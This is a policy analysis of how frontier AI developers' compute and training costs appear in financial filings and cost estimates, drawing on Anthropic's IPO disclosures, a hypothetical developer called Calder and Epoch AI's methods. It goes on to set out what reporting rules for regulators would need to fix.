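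Anthropic also assesses this spending as a whole by dividing its revenue by its entire compute bill. It earned $0.40 of revenue per dollar of compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This ratio is a poor guide to research because it would rise if Anthropic cut its experiments, but also if it raised prices or needed fewer chips to serve customers.

In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent about $9.9 billion on compute, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.72. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long contracts. Compute spending rose by about three-quarters in one quarter, but the number of chips in use must have risen by less, perhaps much less. The lower ratio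 therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a surge in research, and an overseer would need chip-hours to determine how much compute use grew.

Long contracts can also make research spending hard to interpret. Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and can't return the chips in a slow month. Suppose Calder's customers use 10% less than it expected, which frees $0.27 billion of compute, and its researchers use the idle chips for experiments. Research compute rises from $7.0 billion to $7.27 billion, although nobody raised the research budget. An overseer might mistake this for a change of strategy, although Calder really is running more experiments.

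In practice, Anthropic has had more demand from customers than it could meet, so every chip it kept for research reduced its sales. The 73% therefore probably reflects a deliberate choice to invest in future models.

Running compute as one pool can also affect what a company has to publish. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose the significant expenses that its top decision-maker regularly reviews. If that person reviews a single total for compute, the rules don't require a breakdown by use. A breakdown may still exist, because accountants have to divide the compute bill between expense lines. Anthropic, for example, estimated the share of its research compute that went to safety during one week of July.

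### What Anthropic left blank at first

Anthropic's October filing left out third-quarter revenue and the total of the company's future commitments. The full table of contractual obligations was empty, as it had been in the first confidential draft and five confidential amendments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). SEC staff may have seen the figures some other way.

Journalists tried to work out the total by adding up the contracts that Anthropic described. Tom's Hardware arrived at $782–807 billion, of which $145–170 billion was for Google and AMD chips under deals with no fixed price and $637 billion was for the other contracts. A week later, Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion, which left out deals with no fixed price. This was more than $250 billion above the comparable $637 billion that careful readers could find in the October document. Some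 of the difference came from changes after the first filing, such as a $6.8 billion increase in the Google contract. Anthropic had also mentioned other deals in October without describing them.

The total reached $900.9 billion on November 10, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026).

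An overseer would learn most from the one-year figure. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute, so contracts it has already signed suggest that the bill will grow by about 80%. The comparison is rough because payments don't always fall due when the company uses the chips. The longer-term total is less firm because it appears to include up to $120.5 billion for chips rented from SpaceX, under a deal that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in early 2027.

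A lack of money is unlikely to hold Anthropic back for now, and shortages of chips and electricity are more likely to. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, then raised another $107.3 billion from its public offering and a private sale of shares to business partners, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

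A deadline helped bring out the missing figures. Under SEC rules, Anthropic's June accounts would generally have been too old to support a share sale from November 13, according to National Law Review, so the company had to add its unaudited September results if it wanted to sell shares from then on. An AI regulator could use a similar rule and refuse to consider a new model until the developer had supplied recent cost figures.

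### How accounting rules shape the figures

US companies generally have to record research costs as an expense in the year they do the research. The cost of training a model doesn't become an asset in the accounts, as the cost of a factory would, even though the model may earn billions. This helps an overseer see how much a company spent on research in a year, but it is less helpful for finding the cost of a particular model, because the research line combines spending on the current model, its successor and ideas that never worked.

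The rule also makes selling AI look more profitable than it may be. OnlyCFO notes that over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions released within the previous six months. A software company can often sell one product for years, but Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to keep its customers, so part of its research cost is arguably a cost of staying in business.

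For chips that a company owns, the yearly charge depends on how long the company expects to use them. If Calder assumed six years instead of four for the same $4 billion of chips, the charge would fall from $1 billion to $0.67 billion, and its total compute spending would fall to $9.67 billion. Anthropic's accounts depend little on this estimate, since it rents most of its compute and made only $482 million of capital investments in the first half of 2026. The estimate matters much more for Alphabet, which owns large data centres.

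Accountants treat an operating lease much like ordinary rent and a finance lease as a purchase on credit. Suppose Calder leases more chips for five years at $1.2 billion a year. Under an operating lease, it records $1.2 billion a year as an operating cost. Under a finance lease, it calculates what the payments are worth today, about $4.8 billion at 8% interest, and spreads that sum over five years. Its operating cost for the same chips is then $0.96 billion a year, 20% lower, and it records the interest separately. Anthropic has equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom worth about $161 billion before interest, so the type of lease could change its reported compute costs by billions of dollars a year.

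A lease also stays off the company's balance sheet until the chips become available, so an overseer who looked only at the balance sheet would learn about a new data centre late. This delay probably explains part of the gap between Anthropic's $895.4 billion total and the $320 billion in its table of obligations.

Finally, developers pay their researchers partly in shares. The company estimates what the shares are worth when it awards them, then records that value as a staff cost over the period in which the employee earns them. If the share price doubles, awarding a new researcher the same number of shares costs twice as much in the accounts, although the company gets no more research. Companies often publish an adjusted profit that leaves this cost out. CNN Chile reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the first nine months of 2026 but an adjusted operating profit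 of $4.08 billion. Share-based pay accounts for only part of the difference, which probably also includes a $2 billion charge for matching donations. An overseer comparing research costs should use the unadjusted figures, because a company could make its research look cheaper in the adjusted ones by paying researchers more in shares and less in cash.

### OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has no public filing comparable to Anthropic's. It submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that it wouldn't list its shares this year. Its audited accounts for 2025 leaked through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion. OpenAI paid nearly half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest compute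 supplier and a part owner of the company. These totals don't show how much OpenAI spends on training, and one earlier outside estimate ranged from $13 billion to $25 billion depending on what it included.

Before the leak, the best official clue came from Microsoft's accounts. In late 2025, Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses had cut its quarterly net income by $3.1 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI, so OpenAI must have lost very roughly $11 billion in three months, ignoring tax and changes in the stake. A calculation like this can show that a private developer is spending heavily, but not what it is spending on.

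SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. It reports xAI's results within a larger business segment. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts that segment's losses at more than $6 billion a year. The loss could soon become a misleading measure of AI development. Once SpaceX has delivered the full capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, to rent chips. If SpaceX counts the rent in the same segment, a large loss could become a profit even though xAI trains as many models as before.

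Alphabet's accounts are even harder to use, because Google DeepMind is one laboratory inside a very large company. In recent annual reports, Alphabet has included the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", along with corporate overheads, some legal fines and charitable work. Its spending on chips and data centres is public, but Google also rents computing capacity to customers, including Anthropic, so some of the chips Alphabet buys may be used to train Claude. Alphabet's accounts have at times shown more about Anthropic's value than about DeepMind's costs. In one quarter of 2025, Alphabet reported $10.7 billion of gains on shares, which people familiar with the matter told reporters came partly from Anthropic.

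A rule that relied on company accounts would reveal much more about some developers than others. Anthropic would disclose a good deal because AI is its whole business, while Google could run a research programme of the same size and disclose almost nothing about it. A regulator could fix this by asking for accounts of the AI laboratory, whatever company owns it. Google would then need to decide how much of the cost of its shared staff and data centres to charge to DeepMind.

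### What an overseer would still be missing

Anthropic's filing is the most complete of these disclosures, but its expense lines leave out most of what a safety overseer would ask for. Calder's actual full-year figures show what the empty cells could contain.

| What an overseer would want | Anthropic's accounts | Calder's actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| All compute spending | $8.95 billion in six months | $10.0 billion |
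| Compute for paying customers | At most $2.38 billion in six months | $2.7 billion |
| Compute for experiments and unreleased models | Empty | $4.3 billion |
| Compute for the final training run | Empty | $0.8 billion |
| Internal use of its own models | Empty | $0.4 billion |
| Testing and safety research | Empty | $0.6 billion |
| Monitoring models in use | Empty | $0.4 billion |
| Chip-hours for the final training run | Empty | 400 million |
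| Compute planned for next year | $70.7 billion of commitments due, no budget | $15 billion, including $12 billion under contract |

The cells are empty mainly because securities law requires companies to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. Calder's $0.6 billion for testing and safety research is less than 5% of its spending. Halving it would raise profit by $0.3 billion, which would please many shareholders. A safety overseer would want to know about the cut immediately, but it would not be visible in any expense line. Investors would care if weaker testing led to a lawsuit or a ban, but by then it would be too late for the overseer to prevent the harm.

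Investors and safety overseers sometimes need the same information. In its November 2 amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as Rijo reports. Companies give such warnings under securities law because faster research can bring extra safety duties and business risks. But the accounts don't show how much compute Anthropic gives to the agents that do this research, so an overseer couldn't use them to judge how close the company was to the threshold.

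Under a new rule from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, listed companies must show how much of each main expense line went on items such as employee pay and depreciation, starting with their annual reports for 2027. Readers will then see what Anthropic pays its research staff. Rented compute isn't one of the required categories, though, so the largest part of the research line may still not be broken down.

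An AI regulator could require a developer to divide its compute by use and make the parts add up to the total in its published accounts. Calder could still describe an ordinary experiment as safety research, but if it left the experiment out, an auditor would notice the gap.

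## How the cost of one training run is calculated

Company accounts can show a developer's total compute bill, but not the cost of any one training run. Researchers estimate that cost from the number of chips the run used, how long it used them, and the value of an hour of each chip's time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, makes three kinds of estimate. The first counts part of the price of the chips, plus electricity. The second prices the same chip time at cloud rental rates. The third, made for only four models, also includes the cost of experiments and staff. Estimates for the same run can differ by a factor of two or more.

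### A run on Calder's own chips

Calder trained its previous model on a cluster it owned. That run was much smaller than its latest one, which cost $800 million. The earlier run used 50,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation in AI training, for 90 days. Each accelerator cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and the network, so Calder paid $2 billion for the cluster.

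Calder expects to keep the chips for four years, or 1,460 days, so it charges the run for 90 of those days. Dividing the price evenly over time like this is called straight-line depreciation:

Hardware cost = $2 billion × 90 ÷ 1,460 = $123 million

Each accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the whole cluster draws 70 megawatts. Calder pays $70 per megawatt-hour:

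Energy cost = 70 megawatts × 2,160 hours × $70 = $11 million

The run therefore cost about $134 million, or $1.24 for each of its 108 million chip-hours. Renting the same chip-hours at $2.50 each would have cost Calder $270 million.

Calder could truthfully quote $134 million, $270 million or $2 billion, depending on what it was asked. The $134 million is the part of the $2 billion investment that the run used up, plus electricity. The $270 million is what another company would have paid to rent the cluster, so it is roughly what Calder gave up by using the chips itself. The $2 billion is what a newcomer would have to raise to train such a model on its own chips. The gap between the cost of buying the hardware and the cost of using it for one run can be even wider if the run is shorter or the cluster more expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the hardware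 for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final run cost only $40 million.

### The three methods

The researchers' preferred method works like Calder's calculation, except that it doesn't spread the price evenly. They assumed that a chip loses value because newer chips do more computing per dollar, and they set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chip's value falls by a factor of 10^0.14, or about 1.38, each year. It keeps 72% of its value after one year and 28% after four, whereas under Calder's rule it is worth nothing after four. The calculation has two steps:

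Value per chip at the start = purchase price per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

Hardware cost of the run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, which converts the yearly rate into a share of the chip's current value. The hardware cost would be $159 million if Calder started its run as soon as the chips became available, and $115 million if it started a year later, because the chips would already have lost some of their value. Straight-line depreciation gives $123 million in both cases.

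The second formula is a shortcut. An exact calculation needs the length of the run and the number of chips separately, but outsiders more often know only the two multiplied together. For Calder's run, the exact calculation gives $153 million, so the shortcut's estimate is about 4% too high.

Part of the purchase price also has to be estimated, because a chip can't train a large model without servers and a network. When the researchers knew only the price of a chip, they typically multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. A $20,000 chip therefore costs about $40,000 with its share of the server and network, which is what Calder paid.

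The energy formula multiplies five numbers:

Energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × average share of rated power used × data-centre overhead × price per kilowatt-hour

Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used accelerator, at 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its model database, multiplies a chip's rating by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, giving about 1.4 kilowatts at full power. But the researchers estimated that such chips average only about 75% of full power during training. If that were true of Calder's cluster, its energy bill would fall from $11 million to $8 million, but the total cost by only 2%.

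The rental method needs much less information:

Rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The researchers looked up a rental price for the right chip, at about the right date, from the cloud company the developer had probably used. They normally chose the rate for a three-year commitment, because cloud companies had quoted them prices well below the published ones. A rental price includes electricity and networking. It also has to cover the building, its staff and the owner's profit, most of which the purchase method leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If Calder's $123 million of hardware were 60% of its full cost, the full cost would be about $205 million, much closer to the rental figure.

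The fullest method adds experiments and people:

Development cost = (hardware and energy for the final run × a factor for other compute) + (contributors × share of their time × yearly pay × years)

The researchers used a range of 1.2 to 4 for the factor, with a median of 2.2, partly because the team behind Meta's OPT-175B had put the model's total cost at roughly twice that of its largest run. To estimate staff costs, they counted the people named on each model's technical paper and usually assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of a full-time job on the model. Median pay, including shares, was $330,000 a year. Under these assumptions, 400 people working on Calder's previous model for 18 months would have cost about $40 million. With the factor of 2.2, the model's compute would have cost $295 million, for a total of about $335 million.

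Both additions are uncertain. Google's Gemini Ultra paper named 941 contributors, and the researchers had to guess that 428 of them typically gave about 1% of their time. The compute factor now looks too low. The shares that Denain and Wu found for final runs imply that total research compute costs four to ten times as much as the final run, although they counted research on all of a company's models.

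### What the estimates showed

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* covers 41 models from Epoch AI's database of notable models, released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The researchers also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental rates for hardware. On average, chips made up 44% of the cost of a final run, other server components 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Costs calculated from rental rates were about twice as high on average.

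The researchers put a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times around each estimate for a model trained on GPUs, the type of accelerator that Nvidia sells. For GPT-4's run, that range is about $12 million to $160 million. They could check their methods against only two models with known costs, both small by today's standards. Meta's training log implied that the OPT-175B run cost $2 million, while the purchase method gave $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million. BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, probably cost about $1.2 million, between the purchase estimate of $0.8–0.9 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. The purchase method gave too low a figure both times, though two models are a limited test.

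The estimated growth rate is much more certain than the estimated cost of any single model. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost over time and found that the cost of a frontier run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9, doubling about every nine months. Using rental prices doubled the cost estimates but gave a similar growth factor of 2.5 a year, because doubling every estimate doesn't change how fast they grow. Changing the depreciation rate to 0.10 lowered the average cost by 15%, and changing it to 0.18 raised it by 10%, but neither had much effect on the trend. The choice of models mattered more. Excluding those trained on Google's own chips, whose cost is especially uncertain, raised the growth factor to about three a year. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had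 reported the same factor of 2.4 from an earlier sample of 45 models.

Training costs now appear to be growing faster. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still gave a growth rate of 2.4 times a year in September 2025, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times. The newer rate is consistent with two others on the same page. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year.

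The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the same as Calder's latest run, and that it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. The purchase and rental methods both gave that cost, which supports the price used for each hour. But both methods started from the same 246 million hours, which Epoch AI had to infer from vague statements by xAI, so their agreement doesn't confirm the number of hours.

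The trend of costs growing 2.4 times a year implied that a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. No public estimate has reached that level, perhaps because developers publish too little about their largest runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the highest cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have raised it about eighteenfold. Developers' total compute spending has grown very fast over the same period, so it seems more likely that the public data are incomplete than that the largest runs stopped growing.

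### How the assumptions move the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time in Calder's $134 million run.

| Assumption | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Chips last four years, as before | $134 million |
| Chips last three years | $175 million |
| Chips last six years | $93 million |
| Calder gets 20% off the purchase price | $109 million |
| Chips stand idle a fifth of the time, and the runs bear that cost | $165 million |
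| Calder makes its own chips, leaving out design costs | $91 million |
| Calder makes its own chips, including design costs | $106 million |

Assumed chip life makes the largest difference in the table, and experts have disagreed about it. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, financial analysts used to criticise cloud companies for assuming six years because they expected newer chips to make older ones almost worthless. Then demand exceeded supply, and by early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. In October, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rental prices for every chip it tracked were 9% to 143% above what straight-line depreciation over six years would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

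A useful life of six years now looks more reasonable than it did, although the shortage may end. The same evidence counts against the rule that a chip loses 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 28%, of its value every year. If chips gained value during a run, a strict calculation of lost value would treat the hardware as free. A rental price is more sensible in such a market, because the developer could have rented the chips to someone else.

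But rental prices vary with the date, the contract terms and whether the price is advertised or actually paid. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. An index of actual transactions was $2.74 in October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median posted price in November of $3.92 without a commitment and $3.26 when reserved in advance. At these prices, Calder's 108 million chip-hours would cost between $184 million and $423 million.

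Posted prices are a particularly poor guide to what a frontier developer pays. SemiAnalysis explains that large AI companies mostly negotiate four- or five-year contracts in private, and that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved. Posted prices also vary widely between sellers. Sarı found listings for the H200, a newer Nvidia chip, that ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, partly because they bundle different equipment. The two methods agreed for Grok 4 partly because Epoch AI assumed a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. At the posted median of $3.92, the same run would have cost $964 million.

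One of the two meanings of utilisation is the share of time that a cluster is busy. If Calder's chips are idle for a fifth of their lifetime, someone has to decide whether to count the cost of that idle time as part of the cost of training runs. Including it adds $31 million to the cost of this run.

The other meaning is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a run achieves while it is working. This matters when an outsider knows the number of operations but not the chip-hours. Denain and Wu convert one into the other like this:

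Cost = operations ÷ (maximum operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Calder's run performed about 1.35 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training, and Calder achieved 35% of that. An overseer who has the actual chip-hours doesn't need this percentage, but an outsider who lacks them has to estimate it. An outsider who assumed 15%, the low end of the range that Denain and Wu used for this kind of training, would calculate 252 million chip-hours and a rental cost of $630 million instead of $270 million. One who assumed 50%, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, would calculate a cost of $189 million.

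Training costs are hardest to estimate for developers that design their own chips. Google doesn't sell its accelerators, known as TPUs, so they have no purchase price. For one version, the researchers estimated that a chip cost about $2,200 to manufacture, while a GPU of equal performance would have cost about $12,100. They used roughly $5,200, a kind of average of the two. In the table, Calder makes a chip for $6,000 instead of buying one for $20,000. If it also spent $1 billion designing the chip and made 200,000 of them, the design would add $5,000 to the cost of each chip. Google does pay less than a company that buys from Nvidia, so a lower figure isn't necessarily misleading. But an overseer who used cost to judge the size of a training run would underestimate the size of Google's runs.

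### What a reporting rule has to fix

Suppose a competitor rents the same model of chip that Calder owns, does an identical run, and reports a cost of $270 million, while Calder reports $134 million. An official who compared the figures would think the competitor's run was twice the size of Calder's. If a law applied to runs that cost more than $100 million, Calder could escape it by assuming that its chips last six years.

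A rule could avoid most of this by asking for the type of chip, the chip-hours, the number of operations and the metered electricity before asking for costs. A developer has this information for its own runs, although counting the operations takes some work. The rule would need to define a chip-hour, because a large run keeps spare chips on standby and sometimes restarts after a failure. The simplest definition counts every hour for which the developer reserved a chip for the run, whether or not the chip was working. The rule would also need to specify when the run begins and ends.

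The regulator could then publish a standard hourly price for each type of chip and apply it to everyone. At $2.50 an hour, Calder and its competitor would both show a cost of $270 million. The price should come from contracts, not advertisements, and comparisons between years should use the same price for every year. Otherwise, a run in March 2026 would have appeared to cost 38% more than an identical run five months earlier, only because H100 rents had risen. Chips that nobody rents out would need a price based on a similar chip, as in the researchers' estimates for TPUs.

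A developer would also have to report the run's actual cost, so that the run can be connected to the developer's accounts. If the developer rented the chips, this is the contract price after discounts. If it owned them, the rule has to specify how long the chips last, how their value falls over that time, and whether the cost includes the building, idle time and the design of in-house chips. The rule should also cover interest. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* leaves interest out, but at 8% a year, borrowing $2 billion for 90 days costs $39 million, almost four times Calder's energy bill.

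Regulators may not agree on all of these choices, and some are close to arbitrary. For example, a four-year life isn't clearly better than a five-year one. It matters more that every developer uses the same figure every year, because the growth estimates were robust to different assumptions, while the cost estimates for single runs were not.

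## Where an AI development programme begins and ends

Deciding which chip-hours belong to a project is harder for a regulator than setting the price of a chip-hour, which it can do by publishing one. Much of the work behind a model also helps to produce other models, and some of it happened before anyone had planned the model. The choice of which chip-hours to count also affects the total much more than any pricing assumption does. Calder's training run cost $134 million on its own chips, or $270 million at rental prices. Adding the rest of Calder's spending from the same period gives a total 18 times the cost of the run.

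| What Calder counts | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 134 | 134 |
| Fine-tuning | 80 | 214 |
| Abandoned runs | 60 | 274 |
| Teacher data | 120 | **394: the model** |
| Experiments | 700 | 1,094 |
| Research staff | 350 | **1,444: the research programme** |
| Serving customers | 1,000 | **2,444: the company** |

A teacher is a model whose output another model learns from. Calder spent $90 million training a large teacher that it never released, and $30 million running it to produce training data. A company has reason to prefer a low total when it wants to impress customers or stay under a legal threshold, and a high one when it wants to persuade investors that rivals can't catch up.

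### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known misunderstanding of this kind concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In its technical report for the V3 model, published in December 2024, DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went to pre-training and only 5,000 to fine-tuning. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators still compared the figure with the yearly budgets of American laboratories, and on January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

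The figure was probably accurate for what it covered. SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips during its history, about a hundred times as much. That total isn't the cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek also used the chips to train other models and serve customers.

In September 2025, alongside a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000 for R1, a model that works through problems step by step. This covered 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 an hour. R1 started from V3's base model, so a fairer total for the two together is about $5.9 million. DeepSeek drew the boundary for the $294,000 a little wider than the one for V3, including $202,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and $10,000 for producing fine-tuning data. The remaining $82,000 was for R1 itself. DeepSeek disclosed that it had used older A100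 chips for preparatory experiments on a smaller model, but its cost table covered only the H800s.

Even a narrow disclosure can correct outsiders' estimates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cited an estimate that post-training used about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's own chip-hour figures give a share of about 5%.

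The two models also show why it is hard to separate the cost of one model from that of another. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, but V3's fine-tuning had used reasoning examples generated by an internal R1-series model. Neither of DeepSeek's cost tables appears to list the cost of training and running that internal model.

### Work before the final run

Calder spent $60 million on two training runs that it abandoned before the one that succeeded. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by several leading developers, and its counting guidance, the *Issue Brief*, would leave both runs out on the grounds that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from discarded versions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mostly reach the same result. Their general rule counts all computation that contributes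 to a model's capabilities, but they exclude computation that helped only by teaching people something, such as exploratory research. Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer used on the project except resources that anyone can get free.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. The Forum and the Commission want a number that indicates how capable a model may be, and a developer that fails five times before succeeding doesn't end up with a better model than one that succeeds at the first attempt. Casper and colleagues worry more about developers manipulating the count. A legislator who asks what a programme cost should include failed runs, as Casper and colleagues do, because the developer spent money on them and the next developer will probably have failures too.

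Excluding failed runs also lets a developer leave out useful ones by labelling them as failures, since the developer decides which runs it has discarded. Suppose Calder abandons a model and later starts a new run from a saved copy of it. The new model inherits the abandoned model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the Commission's rules require a developer to count the computation used to produce weights that it reuses. To apply this rule, an auditor would need to know what each run started from.

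Calder spends far more on small experiments than on failed runs, and the experiments are harder to assign to a model because several models may benefit from the same one. The Commission avoids this problem by starting a model's life cycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run. That date is fairly easy to verify, but Calder has spent most of its research money by then. As an exception, the Commission counts computation used to generate synthetic data towards the model, even if it took place months before the run.

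Basic research is further still from any product. Calder may employ a team that studies why neural networks learn, with no particular model in mind. Charging that team's costs to whichever model comes out next would be arbitrary, but if a rule ignored basic research, Calder would have an incentive to relabel other experiments as basic research. It would be simpler to report the costs of basic research by year, without assigning them to a model.

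Most of the money probably goes to this earlier work. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024 began with press reports of investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the last amount spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, doubled the $1 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development. It combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. Final runs for released models took roughly $0.5 billion, which leaves $4.5 billion for experiments, unreleased models and everything else.

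The two-year assumption has only a modest effect. If the $1 billion was the full cost for the year, final runs took about 12% of research compute, and if OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, they took about 8%. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives almost $1.2 billion.

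Epoch AI inferred from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. It estimates that OpenAI's split was roughly even that year, with research taking a larger share the year before. No public source divides Anthropic's $4.1 billion between final training runs and other research. If final runs took 10% to 23% of it, as Denain and Wu found at three other companies, they cost $0.4–0.9 billion and other research cost more than $3 billion.

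Those percentages also depend on where boundaries are drawn. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, because developers pay for research well before a launch. At MiniMax, one video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of the estimated training compute, and removing that model's family lowers the company's share from 22.6% to 12.2%. Z.ai's total excludes research run on hardware the company owns or leases. On the same basis, Calder's final run and fine-tuning accounted for $214 million of its $1,094 million of research compute, or about 20%.

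### Abilities that come from other models

Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, can make a capable model look very cheap. Epoch AI, writing with staff from Google DeepMind, separates the costs of training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to generate the student's training data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT's training cost alone would greatly understate the cost of reaching that level of capability.

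The Commission counts running a teacher model to generate data but not training a teacher used in distillation. Casper and colleagues, who would count both, report that an earlier draft of the guidelines included the teacher's training. For Calder, the final wording removes $90 million. It also allows a developer that wants to look small to spend heavily on a teacher, never release it, and sell the student. A cost rule could require developers to report the teacher's full cost unless they have already reported it under another model, in which case they would only need to name that model.

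Generating synthetic data can also take a large share of compute. It took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, which is known for using unusually large amounts of such data. The Commission includes the compute used to generate discarded data, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to an earlier draft of the guidelines, arguing that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset in the final training mix and can't isolate the compute behind the part they do use.

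Counting the discarded samples largely answers this objection, because the developer then needs only the total for the generating job, not a record of which samples it used. It can probably get that total from the software that schedules its chips. The objection is stronger when several models share a dataset. It is also unclear what counts as "synthetic data". The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to build practice environments for it, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Developers also use models to filter and improve text that people wrote.

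The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. The exemption makes sense for text that Calder finds on the web, but less sense for text that Calder generates, posts online and then trains on. Casper and colleagues' exception for a developer's own recent releases would close that gap.

Sometimes the teacher model belongs to a competitor. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. MiniMax's accounts would include whatever it paid for access, but not what Anthropic had spent on developing Claude. Distillation is one reason a follower may need fewer experiments than a leader. A legislator needs the cost of the leader's whole research programme to judge how expensive it is to reach the frontier, and the follower's much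 lower cost to judge how easily others can follow.

A developer can also start from someone else's open model. Under Casper and colleagues' exception for free resources, it wouldn't count the original training. EU guidance has a different test for when the modified version becomes a new model with a new responsible company. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If Calder modified an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it would exceed the threshold by using more than 10²⁵ operations of its own. The lobby submission points out that a modifier may not know how much compute the original took. In a cost report, Calder could name the open model and state only its own spending.

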